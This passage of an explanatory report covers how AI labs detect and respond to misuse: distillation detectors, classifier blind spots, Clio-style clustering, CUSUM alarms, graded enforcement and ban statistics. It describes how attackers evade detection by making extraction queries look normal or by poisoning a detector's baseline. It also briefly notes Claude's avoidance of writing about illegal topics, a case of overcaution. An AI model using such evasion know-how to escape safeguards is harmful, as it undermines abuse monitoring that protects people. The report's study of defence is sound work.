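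The difference shrinks quickly when the window also contains other people's queries, because it is proportional to the square of the attacker's share. At a share of 10%, it is 1% of its full size, or 0.004 in this example. At 5%, it is 0.001, which can easily be mistaken for a chance difference between normal batches.

Liu and colleagues tested the detector on 14 pairs of attacking and normal query sets. The attacking queries came from four published extraction methods and included medical questions, reading-comprehension prompts and text derived from Wikipedia. The normal queries came from real chatbot conversations about medicine and from standard collections of text such as film reviews and news.

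| Attacker's share of the window | Windows flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

Larger windows help because chance differences shrink as the number of queries grows. In another test on five of the pairs, with the attacker's share at 5%, the detector flagged 1.2% of 100-query windows and 74.4% of 1,500-query windows.

The same arithmetic helps explain why mixed traffic weakens methods that judge one account at a time. Researchers have usually tested these methods on accounts that are either wholly benign or wholly hostile. A proxy service breaks that assumption by putting unrelated customers on one account and spreading one customer over many. PRADA, an older detector designed for attacks on image-recognition models, did very badly when Liu and colleagues applied its original method to text, flagging 51.6% of benign users and only 49.0%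 of attackers. The change from images to text probably explains much of that failure, since these users' traffic was not mixed.

The new detector still needs enough traffic to fill a window. An account at Alibaba's peak rate would fill one in less than two days, while an account at Moonshot's relay rate would take about nine months. A lab could combine traffic from accounts it has already linked through payment or login records and test the combined window. Testing all of a service's traffic together would not require links, but the attacker's share of that traffic would usually be tiny.

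Attackers can adapt by choosing queries that look more normal. Liu and colleagues simulated this for one extraction method. Detection fell from 84% to 70% when the attacker's share was 5%, but stayed at 100% when it was 10% or more. The copied model's accuracy on film reviews also fell, from 76% to 67%, so avoiding detection made the operation less productive, as it did with SynchroTrap. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attacker might do better.

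The detector's main weakness is its baseline of supposedly benign traffic. When attacking queries made up 5% of that baseline, the detector flagged 62.7% of the benign windows and almost none of the windows with a 5% attacker share. A lab whose past traffic contains proxy accounts it never found could have this problem without knowing it.

The low false-positive rate also comes from a favourable test. For each pair, Liu and colleagues took the baseline and the benign test windows from the same collection of normal queries. The 0.3% therefore measures how often the detector mistakes familiar traffic for an attack. It is little help in predicting how often the detector would flag a legitimate new customer whose requests differ from everyone else's.

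### Businesses, bystanders and lone users

On a social network, hundreds of accounts doing the same thing at the same time look suspicious because real people rarely act that way. On an API, this pattern often comes from an ordinary program. An insurer might send 50,000 claims a night to a model with the same instructions, from several accounts that share a payment card. This traffic would match many signals for a distillation campaign: uniform requests, coordinated timing, shared payment and no idle periods. Paganini likewise warns that organisations with many developers could trigger false positives.

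A lab can ask the insurer who it is and what the program does, and a real company can usually answer. Registration data may also help, since the insurer has no reason to hide that the accounts are all its own. Similar requests are therefore much stronger evidence when they come from accounts presented as unrelated.

Bans can also affect bystanders. The proxy network with 20,000 accounts mixed distillation with other people's requests. Some of those people may have been students or programmers with no harmful purpose, even if they were breaking the lab's regional rules. Others, like Moonshot's customers, didn't know they were using Claude. SynchroTrap's reviewers faced a similar problem with hijacked accounts, but Facebook could return those accounts to their owners. A lab can't do this for a proxy service's customers, because they have no accounts with the lab.

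Linking accounts helps least against someone who works alone with a single account. In a November 2024 paper described by AsiaOne, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and used them to help train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. One account at Alibaba's peak rate could collect that many answers in six days.

In May 2026, Anthropic found a researcher outside the United States who had used Claude for several weeks to plan and analyse work on dangerous bird flu viruses. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages, all with Anthropic's weaker models, because the stronger ones have classifiers that block such work. There was no group of accounts to find, but the account had suspicious features, including an automatically generated username and a disguised location.

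Anthropic also found researchers using Claude to redesign toxins, work that could lead to new medicines or weapons. Its biological classifier allowed most of this work because it is designed to target known biological weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts for using Claude from unsupported regions, a rule it could enforce without deciding what the research was for.

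## How can a lab notice a kind of misuse it has not seen before?

When OpenAI opened GPT-3, an early language model, to outside developers in June 2020, it expected people to use the model for influence operations. It also worried that people would generate malware with Codex, its model for writing code, and it built its rules and detection systems around such risks. By March 2022 it had stopped hundreds of actors, many of whom had other aims. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) cites spam promoting dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had not anticipated some of the misuse it found, and had underestimated how common other kinds would be.

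OpenAI initially capped the length of the text its models could generate because it expected misuse to resemble earlier influence operations, in which people had written long misleading articles. A pilot study showed that the cap had little effect on violations, and OpenAI came to think that short posts boosting misleading material could be the greater risk. OpenAI also took longer to act on some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them.

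OpenAI published no counts, so outsiders can't tell how much of the misuse was unexpected. The influence operations may also have been better hidden than the medical spam. But OpenAI's account shows that a lab can prepare for the wrong kind of abuse, and a lab that looks only for the abuse it expects has no way to discover that mistake.

### Why a classifier misses new abuse

A classifier trained on known abuse may catch a new kind that resembles it, but not reliably. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, measured this weakness in a classifier that the Chinese company Sangfor sells to businesses for screening requests and answers. The version in service at the end of March 2026 had not been trained on requests for help with gambling. It caught 43% of them and wrongly flagged 18% of the harmless requests in the same test.

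The same classifier erred in the opposite direction on another unfamiliar threat, harmful requests disguised as role-play. It caught 97% of them but also flagged 67% of the harmless requests. New abuse can therefore show up as a surge in false positives, and a lab might respond by making the classifier less sensitive.

After Sangfor identified the gambling problem and trained a new version of the classifier on examples of it, the classifier caught 99% and wrongly flagged 1.5%. An automated process produced such updates in 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand, which shortens the response lag. But the detection lag still depended on how soon someone noticed the problem, and according to Ming and colleagues, Sangfor learned of harmful subjects missing from the training data mainly through customers. For example, a bank might find gambling requests in its own traffic.

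Sangfor also added a search for subjects that nobody had named yet.

1. It converts each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It measures the average distance from each conversation to the ten most similar examples in the classifier's training data.
3. It keeps the conversations that are unusually far away. The cut-off is the distance that only 1% of the training examples exceed when compared with one another.
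4. It groups these conversations and passes any group of 30 or more to staff, who decide whether it is a new harm, a harmless change in use or noise.

The cut-off lets through about 1% of familiar traffic. On a service with ten million conversations a day, that would be 100,000, so most of the sorting happens in the last step. The distance also measures only unfamiliarity, so questions about a newly released video game could score as high as a new type of fraud, and a person has to tell them apart.

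### Reading a random sample

Random sampling, which Facebook used to estimate prevalence, doesn't depend on a classifier or on anyone's forecast. The uncertainty of the estimate depends on the size of the sample. If reviewers find that a share p of a sample of n is abusive, the usual 95% confidence interval is p plus or minus:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If a lab repeated the sampling many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated would contain the true share. For Facebook's daily sample of 20,000 accounts, with 3.8% of accounts fake, the margin is 0.27 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 3.5% to 4.1%. Facebook could therefore notice if fake accounts grew by a fifth.

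Measuring how common a rare kind of abuse is takes a far larger sample, because the precision of the estimate depends mainly on how many abusive cases the sample contains. About 15 cases give a margin of error of roughly half the estimate, and about 380 give a margin of a tenth.

| Share of conversations that are abusive | Sample with a 95% chance of including at least one | Sample for a margin of half the estimate | Sample for a margin of a tenth |
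|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1,500 | 38,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 150,000 | 3.8 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1.5 million | 38 million |

A sample with no abuse in it still gives an upper limit on the share of all conversations that are abusive. If reviewers find no abuse in n conversations, the 95% upper limit is about 3 ÷ n. For 20,000 conversations the limit is 0.015%, which would allow for up to 15,000 abusive conversations a day on a service that handles 100 million.

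Human reviewers would need 25,000 hours to read 1.5 million conversations at one a minute. A language model could screen them first and flag any that seem concerning. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless conversations, reviewers would have to read about 1,500 mistakes along with the 15 real cases, which would take about 25 hours. The estimate would then cover only abuse that the model flagged. To find new kinds of misuse, asking the model a broad question, such as whether anyone could be hurt or deceived, should work better than giving it a list of known violations.

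A lab could save effort by sampling more heavily from conversations that its classifiers score highly, then correcting for this when it estimates how common misuse is. Suppose a million conversations contain ten abusive ones, and nine of those are among the 10,000 with the highest scores. Reviewers who read all 10,000 will find the nine but miss the tenth, which is somewhere in the other 990,000, along with any new kind of misuse that the classifiers don't recognise. The lab therefore has to choose part of its sample without regard to the scores.

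It also matters whether a lab samples conversations or accounts. Facebook sampled accounts, and a lab could do the same by reviewing, for example, a month of each sampled account's activity. This would still not show that the users of fifty accounts were all asking for the same thing.

### Grouping conversations by topic

Clio, a system that Anthropic introduced in December 2024, looks for patterns across accounts. It shows people descriptions of groups of conversations, so they don't have to read each conversation. The paper *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes five steps in this process.

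1. Claude reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted done. Ordinary software records other facts, such as the number of messages.
2. The system turns the answers to one question into embeddings and groups them with a method called k-means. This places a chosen number of centres among the embeddings, assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats.
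3. Claude reads a sample of the summaries in each group and writes a title and description.
4. Claude and k-means arrange the groups, often thousands of them, under broader headings.
5. An analyst explores the result on a map, which can be coloured by language, growth or how concerning the conversations seem.

When Anthropic uses Clio for general research, it tells Claude to leave out private details, drops groups with too few accounts or conversations, and has a model remove any description that still contains private information. In safety investigations, it skips the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and it can trace a group back to its accounts. A few authorised employees may then read the conversations.

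To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 known subjects. Clio put 94% under the right subject, compared with 5% for guessing. On a similar set about illegal or unethical subjects, it got 84% right. Some of those subjects overlapped, and Claude's tendency to avoid writing about them may have made the test data worse. The results show that Clio can sort conversations into large groups, since each subject in the main test had nearly a thousand conversations on average. They provide little evidence about whether it would isolate a new scheme that accounts for 15 conversations in a million.

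Clio's results from real use are more relevant. In one case, it grouped many accounts that were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single request broke the rules, but investigators concluded that automated accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them. In another group, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt to get sexually explicit role-play. Clio also revealed accounts reselling access to Claude. Some of these operations varied their wording enough that a search for matching text would miss them, but the meaning stayed similar.

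Anthropic also ran Clio when it expected surprises. It did so when it released a Claude model that could operate a computer in October 2024, and before that year's US elections, when it was concerned about large-scale deception. As at OpenAI, the common violation was more mundane than the one the lab had feared. Most of the election activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaign work that its rules forbade, such as writing campaign material.

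A lab can also look for groups of conversations where two judgements disagree. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared each group's average rating with how often the safety classifiers had flagged it. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. If Claude rated a group as concerning but the classifiers rarely flagged it, the classifiers might be missing misuse, as the team found with translations of explicit material. If the classifiers flagged a group more than Claude's ratings suggested they should, the flags might be mistaken, as they were for advice on job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

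Clio finds patterns only across many conversations, so Tamkin and colleagues warn that it can't pick out a single case of extreme misuse. If a million conversations fall into 5,000 groups, the average group has 200, and 15 conversations about something new will probably end up in a larger group whose title describes something else. But the method is cheap. Its designers estimated that 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81 to process, so the sample of 1.5 million in the table above would have cost about $730 at 2024 prices.

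### What came after Clio

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. In 2026, researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, which evaluates frontier models, used it to study roughly 250,000 conversations each. They saw only the system's groupings and totals. Some groupings described violations of Anthropic's rules, so research on ordinary use can turn up abuse that nobody was looking for. Anthropic says it routinely passes such findings to its safeguards team.

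A lab can't rely on simply counting the groups. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the guidance written for those researchers, warns that two runs on the same data produce different groups. A group that appears this week may consist of conversations that were in three other groups last week. Descriptions also tend to be exaggerated. If a researcher asks what went wrong in a conversation, Claude will name a problem even when nothing did, unless the researcher offers "nothing notable" as an answer. Each conversation also goes into only one group, so the roughly 10% that cover several topics lose part of their content.

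Anthropic recommends measuring prevalence with classifiers that use fixed categories, and using groups of similar conversations to understand what each category contains. For misuse, a lab could reverse the order. An analyst would find a suspicious group, write a definition of it, and have a classifier count matching conversations every day.

Other researchers have studied the privacy of systems like Clio. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) presents an attack that extracts private information from their output. However, privacy specialists at Imperial College London had two weeks with the groups from Anthropic's pilot and could not identify any user. *Urania* (2025) introduced a version with differential privacy, which mathematically guarantees that adding or removing one conversation barely changes the probability of any given output.

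*CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) offers the same guarantee with a simpler method. A model reduces each conversation to a short summary and a few keywords. The system counts how many conversations contain each keyword, adds random noise to the counts, and discards keywords whose noisy counts are too low. The model then proposes topics from the remaining keywords and sorts the summaries into them. In most of the tests by Cohen and colleagues, who work at Google, this method produced better topics than *Urania*, especially under strict privacy settings.

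The privacy guarantee makes new misuse harder to find. A new scheme starts with a few conversations, and the noise and the cut-off are meant to hide anything that appears in only a few. At the strictest setting no keywords survive, and the model invents topics from its general knowledge, which can't include a scheme that began last week. The system is also not allowed to reveal which conversation belongs to which topic, so investigators could not use its output to find the accounts involved. A lab could publish such results safely, but it would still need something like Anthropic's restricted safety runs for enforcement.

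### Detecting a change in the counts

Once a lab has fixed categories, it can count the cases in each one daily and test whether the counts have risen. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence over several days, so it can detect a modest increase that might never produce a single extreme day.

Take a category with an average of 20 conversations a day, and suppose the lab wants to notice an increase to 30. If the conversations arrive independently, the daily counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for such events, and each day's count gets this score:

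score = count × ln(30 ÷ 20) − (30 − 20) = 0.405 × count − 10

The score is positive when the count is 25 or more, because such a count fits an average of 30 better than an average of 20. The test keeps a running total of the scores, resets it to zero whenever it would become negative, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. A threshold of ln(1,000), or 6.9, keeps false alarms to at most one per 1,000 days on average.

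Suppose the counts on five days are 22, 19, 31, 28 and 33. The first two scores are negative, so the total stays at zero. The next three are 2.6, 1.4 and 3.4, which add up to 7.4. That passes the threshold of 6.9 and triggers the alarm on the fifth day, though none of those three days would have triggered it alone.

A simple approximation gives the average delay:

delay ≈ ln(average time between false alarms) ÷ information gained per day

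The information gained per day is the average score while the increase lasts. Here it is 0.405 × 30 − 10, or 2.16, so the delay is 6.9 ÷ 2.16, or about 3 days.

Suppose the same ten extra conversations a day arrive in a category that normally gets 10,000. The information gained falls to 0.005 per day, because counts that large vary by about 100 from day to day by chance. The formula gives a delay of about 1,400 days, which is longer than the 1,000 days between false alarms and suggests that the approximation no longer holds. A threshold of 6.9 is much too strict when each day adds so little information. If the threshold is lowered to give exactly one false alarm per 1,000 days, the delay is about 240 days. Even that is optimistic, because it assumes that the lab knows its normal average to within a tenth of a percent and that the average never changes.

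The lab can do much better by dividing the traffic into segments, for instance by topic and language. Suppose the 10,000 conversations fall into 500 segments of about 20 each, and the ten extra ones all land in the same segment.

| What the lab tests | False alarms over the whole service | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| One total of 10,000 a day | One per 1,000 days | About 240 days |
| 500 segments, each with one false alarm per 1,000 days | One every two days | About 3 days |
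| 500 segments, each with one false alarm per 500,000 days | One per 1,000 days | About 6 days |

Five hundred tests produce 500 times as many false alarms as one. The lab can either investigate an alarm every other day or raise the threshold in each segment. Raising the threshold delays detection by only three more days, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms.

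This works only if the abuse is concentrated in a segment. If the ten conversations are spread evenly over all 500 segments, each gets one extra conversation every 50 days, and no test will detect it. A lab can't know in advance which way of dividing conversations will expose a scheme it has never seen, so it may need several, such as by topic, language, country and route of registration, and each adds false alarms. Segments defined by ordinary uses can also expose abuse. For example, a count of requests for search-engine keywords, which are usually legitimate, could have revealed the spam accounts that Clio found.

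The lab also has to choose the size of increase the test should detect. With the settings above, a rise from 20 to 24 a day would take roughly a month to trigger an alarm, because a typical day's count of 24 still scores slightly below zero.

### Harmless changes in the baseline

A CUSUM test detects a change in the average, whatever the cause, and real traffic changes constantly. In its March report on the economic uses of Claude, Anthropic (2026) compared conversations from November 2025 and February 2026. Coursework had fallen from 19% to 12%, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Personal use had risen from 35% to 42% as rising sign-ups brought in more casual users. If a category of 10,000 conversations a day grew overnight by the same proportion as personal use, it would have 2,000 extra a day, and a test set to detect ten extra a day would raise an alarm by the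 second day.

Some harmless changes look like abuse. On the API, the share of work that Anthropic classed as automated sales and outreach at least doubled over the same three months. That work included collecting data on customers and drafting emails to strangers. A growing spam operation would produce the same increase, so a person would have to look at the accounts to tell whether it came from spam or ordinary sales work.

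The way a lab counts tasks can also change the numbers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, divides a job into many small requests, and each may count as a separate task. So when programmers moved from the chat website to this tool, the number of tasks could grow without anyone doing more work.

New models shift the baseline because people try them out and soon attempt things the old ones couldn't do. Latent Space, a newsletter on AI engineering, noted that a measure of how long Claude Code works without interruption rose from 25 minutes in September to more than 45 in January. The measure dipped when the number of users suddenly doubled in early 2026, then recovered with the release of a new model, and these changes had nothing to do with misuse.

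A price cut can have a similar effect. A shop that could only afford to have a model sort half its customer emails may start sorting all of them, doubling its traffic overnight. In a small segment, one new customer is enough to set off the alarm. If a translation firm starts sending 30 requests a day in a language that normally gets 20, the first day's count of 50 scores 10.3 and triggers it.

Counting active accounts instead of requests would remove this last false alarm, because the translation firm adds only one account, but it would also hide a single operator who sends thousands of requests. The lab can detect unusually fast growth in a segment, even during a general surge after a launch, by comparing that segment with the rest of the service. Hourly data may also help distinguish a program that runs every night at 2 a.m. from a crowd of new users. By June, Anthropic (2026) was sampling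 usage finely enough to see such hourly patterns.

Ignoring alarms for a week or two after a launch is the simplest remedy but also the most dangerous. People with bad intentions try new models too, and at launch the lab knows least about what they will attempt.

### More misuse, or better detection?

Even a clear rise in confirmed misuse can be hard to interpret. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, adding points for the threat the person posed, how much Claude contributed, and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

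Chance can't explain a jump of that size. If the two halves had equal numbers of accounts, the margin of error on the difference would be about 7 percentage points. But there are at least four other explanations, and several may be true at once.

- **Behaviour changed.** Attackers may really have begun to use Claude for more dangerous work.
- **Detection improved.** Anthropic may have become better at catching the dangerous users. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that this may account for part of the rise.
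- **Selection changed.** The 832 are a subset of the accounts that Anthropic banned, chosen because investigators had enough detail to classify their techniques. Investigators probably look longest at the cases that worry them most.
- **The scoring changed.** The risk score draws partly on Anthropic's own safety classifiers, so an updated classifier could give the same conduct a higher score.

Better detection alone could raise the share of a lab's cases that are higher-risk, even if the attackers don't change. Suppose 500 higher-risk and 500 low-risk attackers use the service in each half of the year. In the first half, the lab catches 100 of the higher-risk attackers and 200 of the others, so 33% of its cases are higher-risk. In the second half, it catches 255 and 200, and the share rises to 56%. To produce that rise, the lab would have to become about two and a half times as good at catching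 higher-risk attackers, with no improvement on the rest. That is a large improvement to expect from better detection alone, but a new classifier aimed at dangerous techniques might account for much of it.

Guru and colleagues offer other evidence that behaviour changed. Requests for help with finding user accounts inside a network the attacker had already entered rose by 8.9%, while requests for help with phishing fell by 8.6%. But a detector that had become better at recognising work inside networks would produce the same pattern. The median number of techniques per account is more informative. It was 16 in both halves, so it seems unlikely that investigators were just recording each case in more detail.

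Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter report for a wider audience, says the rise is consistent with AI making attackers more dangerous but omits the caveat about detection. The longer report also states that the number of people using AI for hacking is growing, which a selected set of banned accounts can't establish.

The study also shows that existing categories can hide new conduct. Guru and colleagues sorted 13,873 observed actions using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques, and every action fitted a category. Yet the most dangerous operation in the data used 30 techniques, no more than many medium-risk accounts did. It stood out because its operators had built software through which Claude carried out successive stages of an attack, largely by itself. The catalogue had no entry for that, so a lab that tracked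 only the number and type of techniques would have seen nothing unusual.

A lab is better able than outsiders to tell a change in misuse from a change in its own methods. It can keep last year's detector running alongside the new one and compare only the accounts that the old one would have caught in each period. It can also remove the dates from case files from both periods, shuffle them, and have the same reviewers rescore them. A random sample judged by fixed rules would not depend on a detector, but it would have to be very large if attackers are rare.

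## What should happen after an account is flagged?

Suppose a lab has 100 million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to serious abusers. Its classifier flags 90% of the abusers' accounts and 0.1% of the rest. That gives 900 correct flags and about 100,000 false ones. If the lab automatically banned every flagged account, it would shut out about 111 innocent people for each abuser.

A second check can improve these odds. Here it keeps 90% of the flagged abusers but only 1% of the flagged innocent users.

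| Stage | Abusers | Innocent users | Share of accounts that are abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 0.001% |
| After the classifier | 900 | About 100,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second check | 810 | About 1,000 | 45% |

Automatic bans would still be wrong more often than right, but there are now few enough accounts for people to review. At 20 minutes per account, reviewers would need about 600 hours for the remaining 1,810, compared with more than 33,000 hours for every account the classifier flagged. But the two checks have missed 190 of the 1,000 abusers.

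The second check works this well only if its mistakes are independent of the classifier's. A novelist's murder scene that triggers one classifier may well trigger another given the same text. If the second check left 20% of the innocent users flagged instead of 1%, about 20,000 of them would remain, and only 4% of the flagged accounts would be abusive. A different kind of evidence, such as payment records or a tip from another company, is more likely to distinguish a novelist from someone planning a murder.

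Real misuse can be about as rare as in this example. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, in which requests that broke the company's election rules made up about 0.002%, or one in 50,000. If that percentage refers to the whole sample, it represents about five conversations, and with so few, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.0006% to 0.005%.

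Even a very precise detector can wrongly flag many users on a very large service. *Evaluating Changes to Fake Account Verification Systems*, a study of Facebook by Kozlov, Yuen and colleagues, notes that a detector whose flags were right 99% of the time would misidentify hundreds of thousands of users a day on a platform with billions. The paper concludes that a platform needs responses that do little harm when the flag is wrong.

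Software usually handles clear cases while people decide difficult ones. This works best if the automatic actions are mild and easy to reverse. People can also audit the software, as Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes.

### Responses short of a ban

Platforms have many responses between doing nothing and closing an account. *Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh et al., 2025), a paper by Meta engineers, lists warnings, reduced visibility for a post, CAPTCHAs, deletion and temporary bans. Some platforms escalate through "strikes". According to the paper, YouTube gave a warning for a first violation, temporarily restricted what the user could post after each later strike, and removed the channel after three strikes within 90 days. Facebook restricted particular features after early strikes, and after further strikes it stopped the user from posting for increasingly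 long periods.

Strikes suit people who don't know the rules or will stop when told to. They are less useful against a professional operator, who learns of the detection from the first warning and can prepare a replacement account.

A lab can limit how much an account uses the model, switch off a feature, ask for identification or block a single answer. The right choice depends on what the user is trying to get from the model. A usage limit hinders a company collecting millions of answers for distillation, but doesn't stop someone who wants one dangerous answer. Some governments expect a graded response. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) reports that China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to act against illegal use, including by issuing warnings, restricting functions and suspending accounts.

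Companies can also delay or conceal a response so that operators don't learn how they were detected. A platform may wait and close many accounts on the same day or, as Facebook did, hide a phisher's messages from the intended victims. At a lab, concealment can do more harm to legitimate users, because someone who unknowingly gets a worse answer may rely on it and has no reason to appeal. In June 2026, after a backlash over silent downgrades in Claude Fable 5, Anthropic said it would tell users when it rejected or downgraded a request on national security grounds (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Concealment is easier to justify for an account that investigators have already tied to an operation than for one that a classifier has flagged once.

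### Predictive Response Optimization

Engineers have usually written fixed rules for choosing among these responses, such as disabling an account if its score passes a threshold. Meta built Predictive Response Optimization, or PRO, to choose by predicting what would happen after each possible action. In a simple case with one kind of abuse and one kind of cost, PRO gives each action a score and prefers the lowest:

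score = predicted abuse + w × predicted cost to legitimate use

The weight w is the amount of abuse the company would tolerate to avoid one unit of harm to legitimate users. Suppose an account posts both spam and genuine messages, and PRO predicts the following for the next week.

| Action | Spam posts | Genuine posts lost | Score if w = 5 | Score if w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
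| Show a CAPTCHA | 30 | 1 | 35 | 32 |
| Disable the account | 0 | 10 | 50 | 20 |

PRO shows a CAPTCHA if losing a genuine post counts as much as allowing five spam posts, but disables the account if it counts only as much as allowing two. Managers set an overall limit on each kind of harm, and the system adjusts these weights to stay within those limits.

PRO bases its predictions on what happened after Meta took each action against earlier accounts, and Meta retrains it daily. It also adds some randomness to its choices, so it keeps learning about actions that currently look worse.

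Meta tested PRO in 2023 against scraping, in which programs copy people's information in bulk. It took accounts that its classifiers had flagged as automated and randomly assigned each one to PRO or to the existing rules. On Instagram, scraping requests over two weeks averaged 6,830 per account under PRO and 16,700 under the existing rules, a reduction of 59%. These counts gave more weight to requests that returned more personal information. On Facebook the reduction was only 4.5%. Wilson and colleagues attribute the smaller reduction to Facebook's more sophisticated existing rules and to having spent less time adapting PRO to Facebook.

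The test showed no significant harm to users, measured by the average number of days accounts were active and the average number of bug reports. But these averages cover every account in the test. Meta had set its classifiers so that about 90% of their flags were correct, so most of the accounts were probably scrapers, and the averages could easily hide harm to the legitimate minority.

PRO also adjusted when scrapers adapted. A new warning screen on Instagram at first cut scraping by 15%, and PRO used it on 13% of the accounts. A month later, some scrapers had learned to get past the screen, and PRO used it on only 4%. When a bug left people stuck in a check that required photos of their face, PRO stopped using that check within two days.

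This approach requires measuring abuse after each action. A lab could try it on resellers or distillation, where it can count at least some of the suspicious requests. It could not use the approach to learn how to respond to someone who may be planning violence, because such cases are rare, the lab seldom learns the outcome, and experimenting with a mild response could lead to deaths.

### Does verification stop the right accounts?

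A CAPTCHA or phone check is useful only if real people pass it and the operators of fake accounts don't. The pass rate alone can't show this. Suppose Facebook sends 1,000 suspected accounts through an old check and another 1,000 through a new one, and 400 pass the old check while 450 pass the new one. If the extra 50 are 10 real people and 40 fakes, the new check is probably worse despite its higher pass rate.

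Kozlov and colleagues developed a way to tell these results apart, which Facebook tested in 2018 and 2019.

1. Facebook randomly assigns suspected accounts to the old check or the new one.
2. It lets the accounts that pass back onto the site and waits for a set period.
3. A program then labels each account as probably real, probably abusive or too inactive to judge. It uses signals such as the number of friends, time spent on the site and complaints from other users.
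4. Facebook compares the labels for the two groups, and people review a sample before the company adopts the new check.

In November 2018, 73% of the accounts that the program labelled abusive were abusive, and it found 61% of all abusive accounts. That is far too inaccurate for banning anyone, but it is good enough to show which of two checks lets through more fake accounts. With the program, people had to label only about 20,000 accounts instead of 70,000 across more than 120 experiments.

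An early version treated having a phone number as a sign that an account was real. But one of the checks asked for a phone number, so using that check more often would have appeared to let through more real people. Kozlov and colleagues removed this signal. Facebook also left a small share of accounts on the old check after introducing a new one. It kept comparing the two groups and found three cases in which attackers had adapted.

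A lab could evaluate identity checks in the same way, by watching whether the accounts that pass go on to behave like resellers, judging by the volume, timing and mix of their requests.

### Ban at once or keep watching?

An immediate ban can achieve little because operators replace lost accounts. Suppose an operator runs 200 accounts, the lab has found 20 of them, and the operator can replace any lost account in three days. If the lab bans the 20 immediately, the operator loses 60 account-days of use. If the lab instead watches for five days, raises the number found to 180, and bans them together, the operator loses 540. The operator may also need longer to replace so many accounts at once, which would increase the advantage of waiting.

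But during those five days, the lab knowingly continues to serve the operator. If the operator is using the accounts for a romance scam, victims keep losing money. If one answer could help someone build a weapon, waiting is indefensible. There is also little reason to wait when the evidence points to one person acting alone.

A lab can sometimes leave an account open while blocking its harmful requests. Investigators can then keep learning from the user's requests, while the user gets less out of the model. Wilson and colleagues treat collecting more evidence as a possible action, alongside blocking or banning. A lab that waits should set a deadline in advance, because investigators can almost always find a reason to watch for another week.

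### What Anthropic's ban figures reveal

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans every six months, together with the number of appeals and successful appeals.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
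| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, the number of bans rose almost eightfold and the success rate of appeals more than tripled. The increase in bans doesn't show that misuse grew by the same factor. In early 2025, Anthropic (2025) described bans as a response to violations of its usage policy, and its next update (Anthropic, 2025) did the same. By January 2026, Anthropic (2026) also mentioned its terms of service and its rules on supported countries. The fraudulent accounts of proxy services may therefore account for much of the increase, but the totals don't separate bans by reason.

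The appeals don't reveal the false-positive rate either. In the first half of 2026, users filed about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans, according to Anthropic (2026). If every unappealed ban was correct, Anthropic wrongly banned about 42,000 accounts. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, the number is about 1.2 million. The true number could be anywhere in between, or outside this range if reviewers often reject valid appeals. Innocent users may be more likely to appeal than resellers with thousands of disposable accounts, which would put the true number closer to the lower figure. But some innocent users open an account with a competitor instead of appealing. Anthropic could narrow the range by having reviewers re-examine a random sample of all its bans and publishing the result.

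Klyman found in 2024 that developers rarely disclosed how they enforced their policies. He also warned that strict enforcement could obstruct research and other beneficial uses. Labs also have a financial reason to be lenient. Customers whose use broke Anthropic's rules accounted for an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). Anthropic disclosed this to prospective investors and cautioned that tighter restrictions could slow its growth.

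### Tumbler Ridge

Banning an account protects the service but may not protect the people its user intends to harm. On 10 February 2026, a shooter attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. Police alleged that the 18-year-old suspect killed eight people and injured about 25 before taking her own life, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

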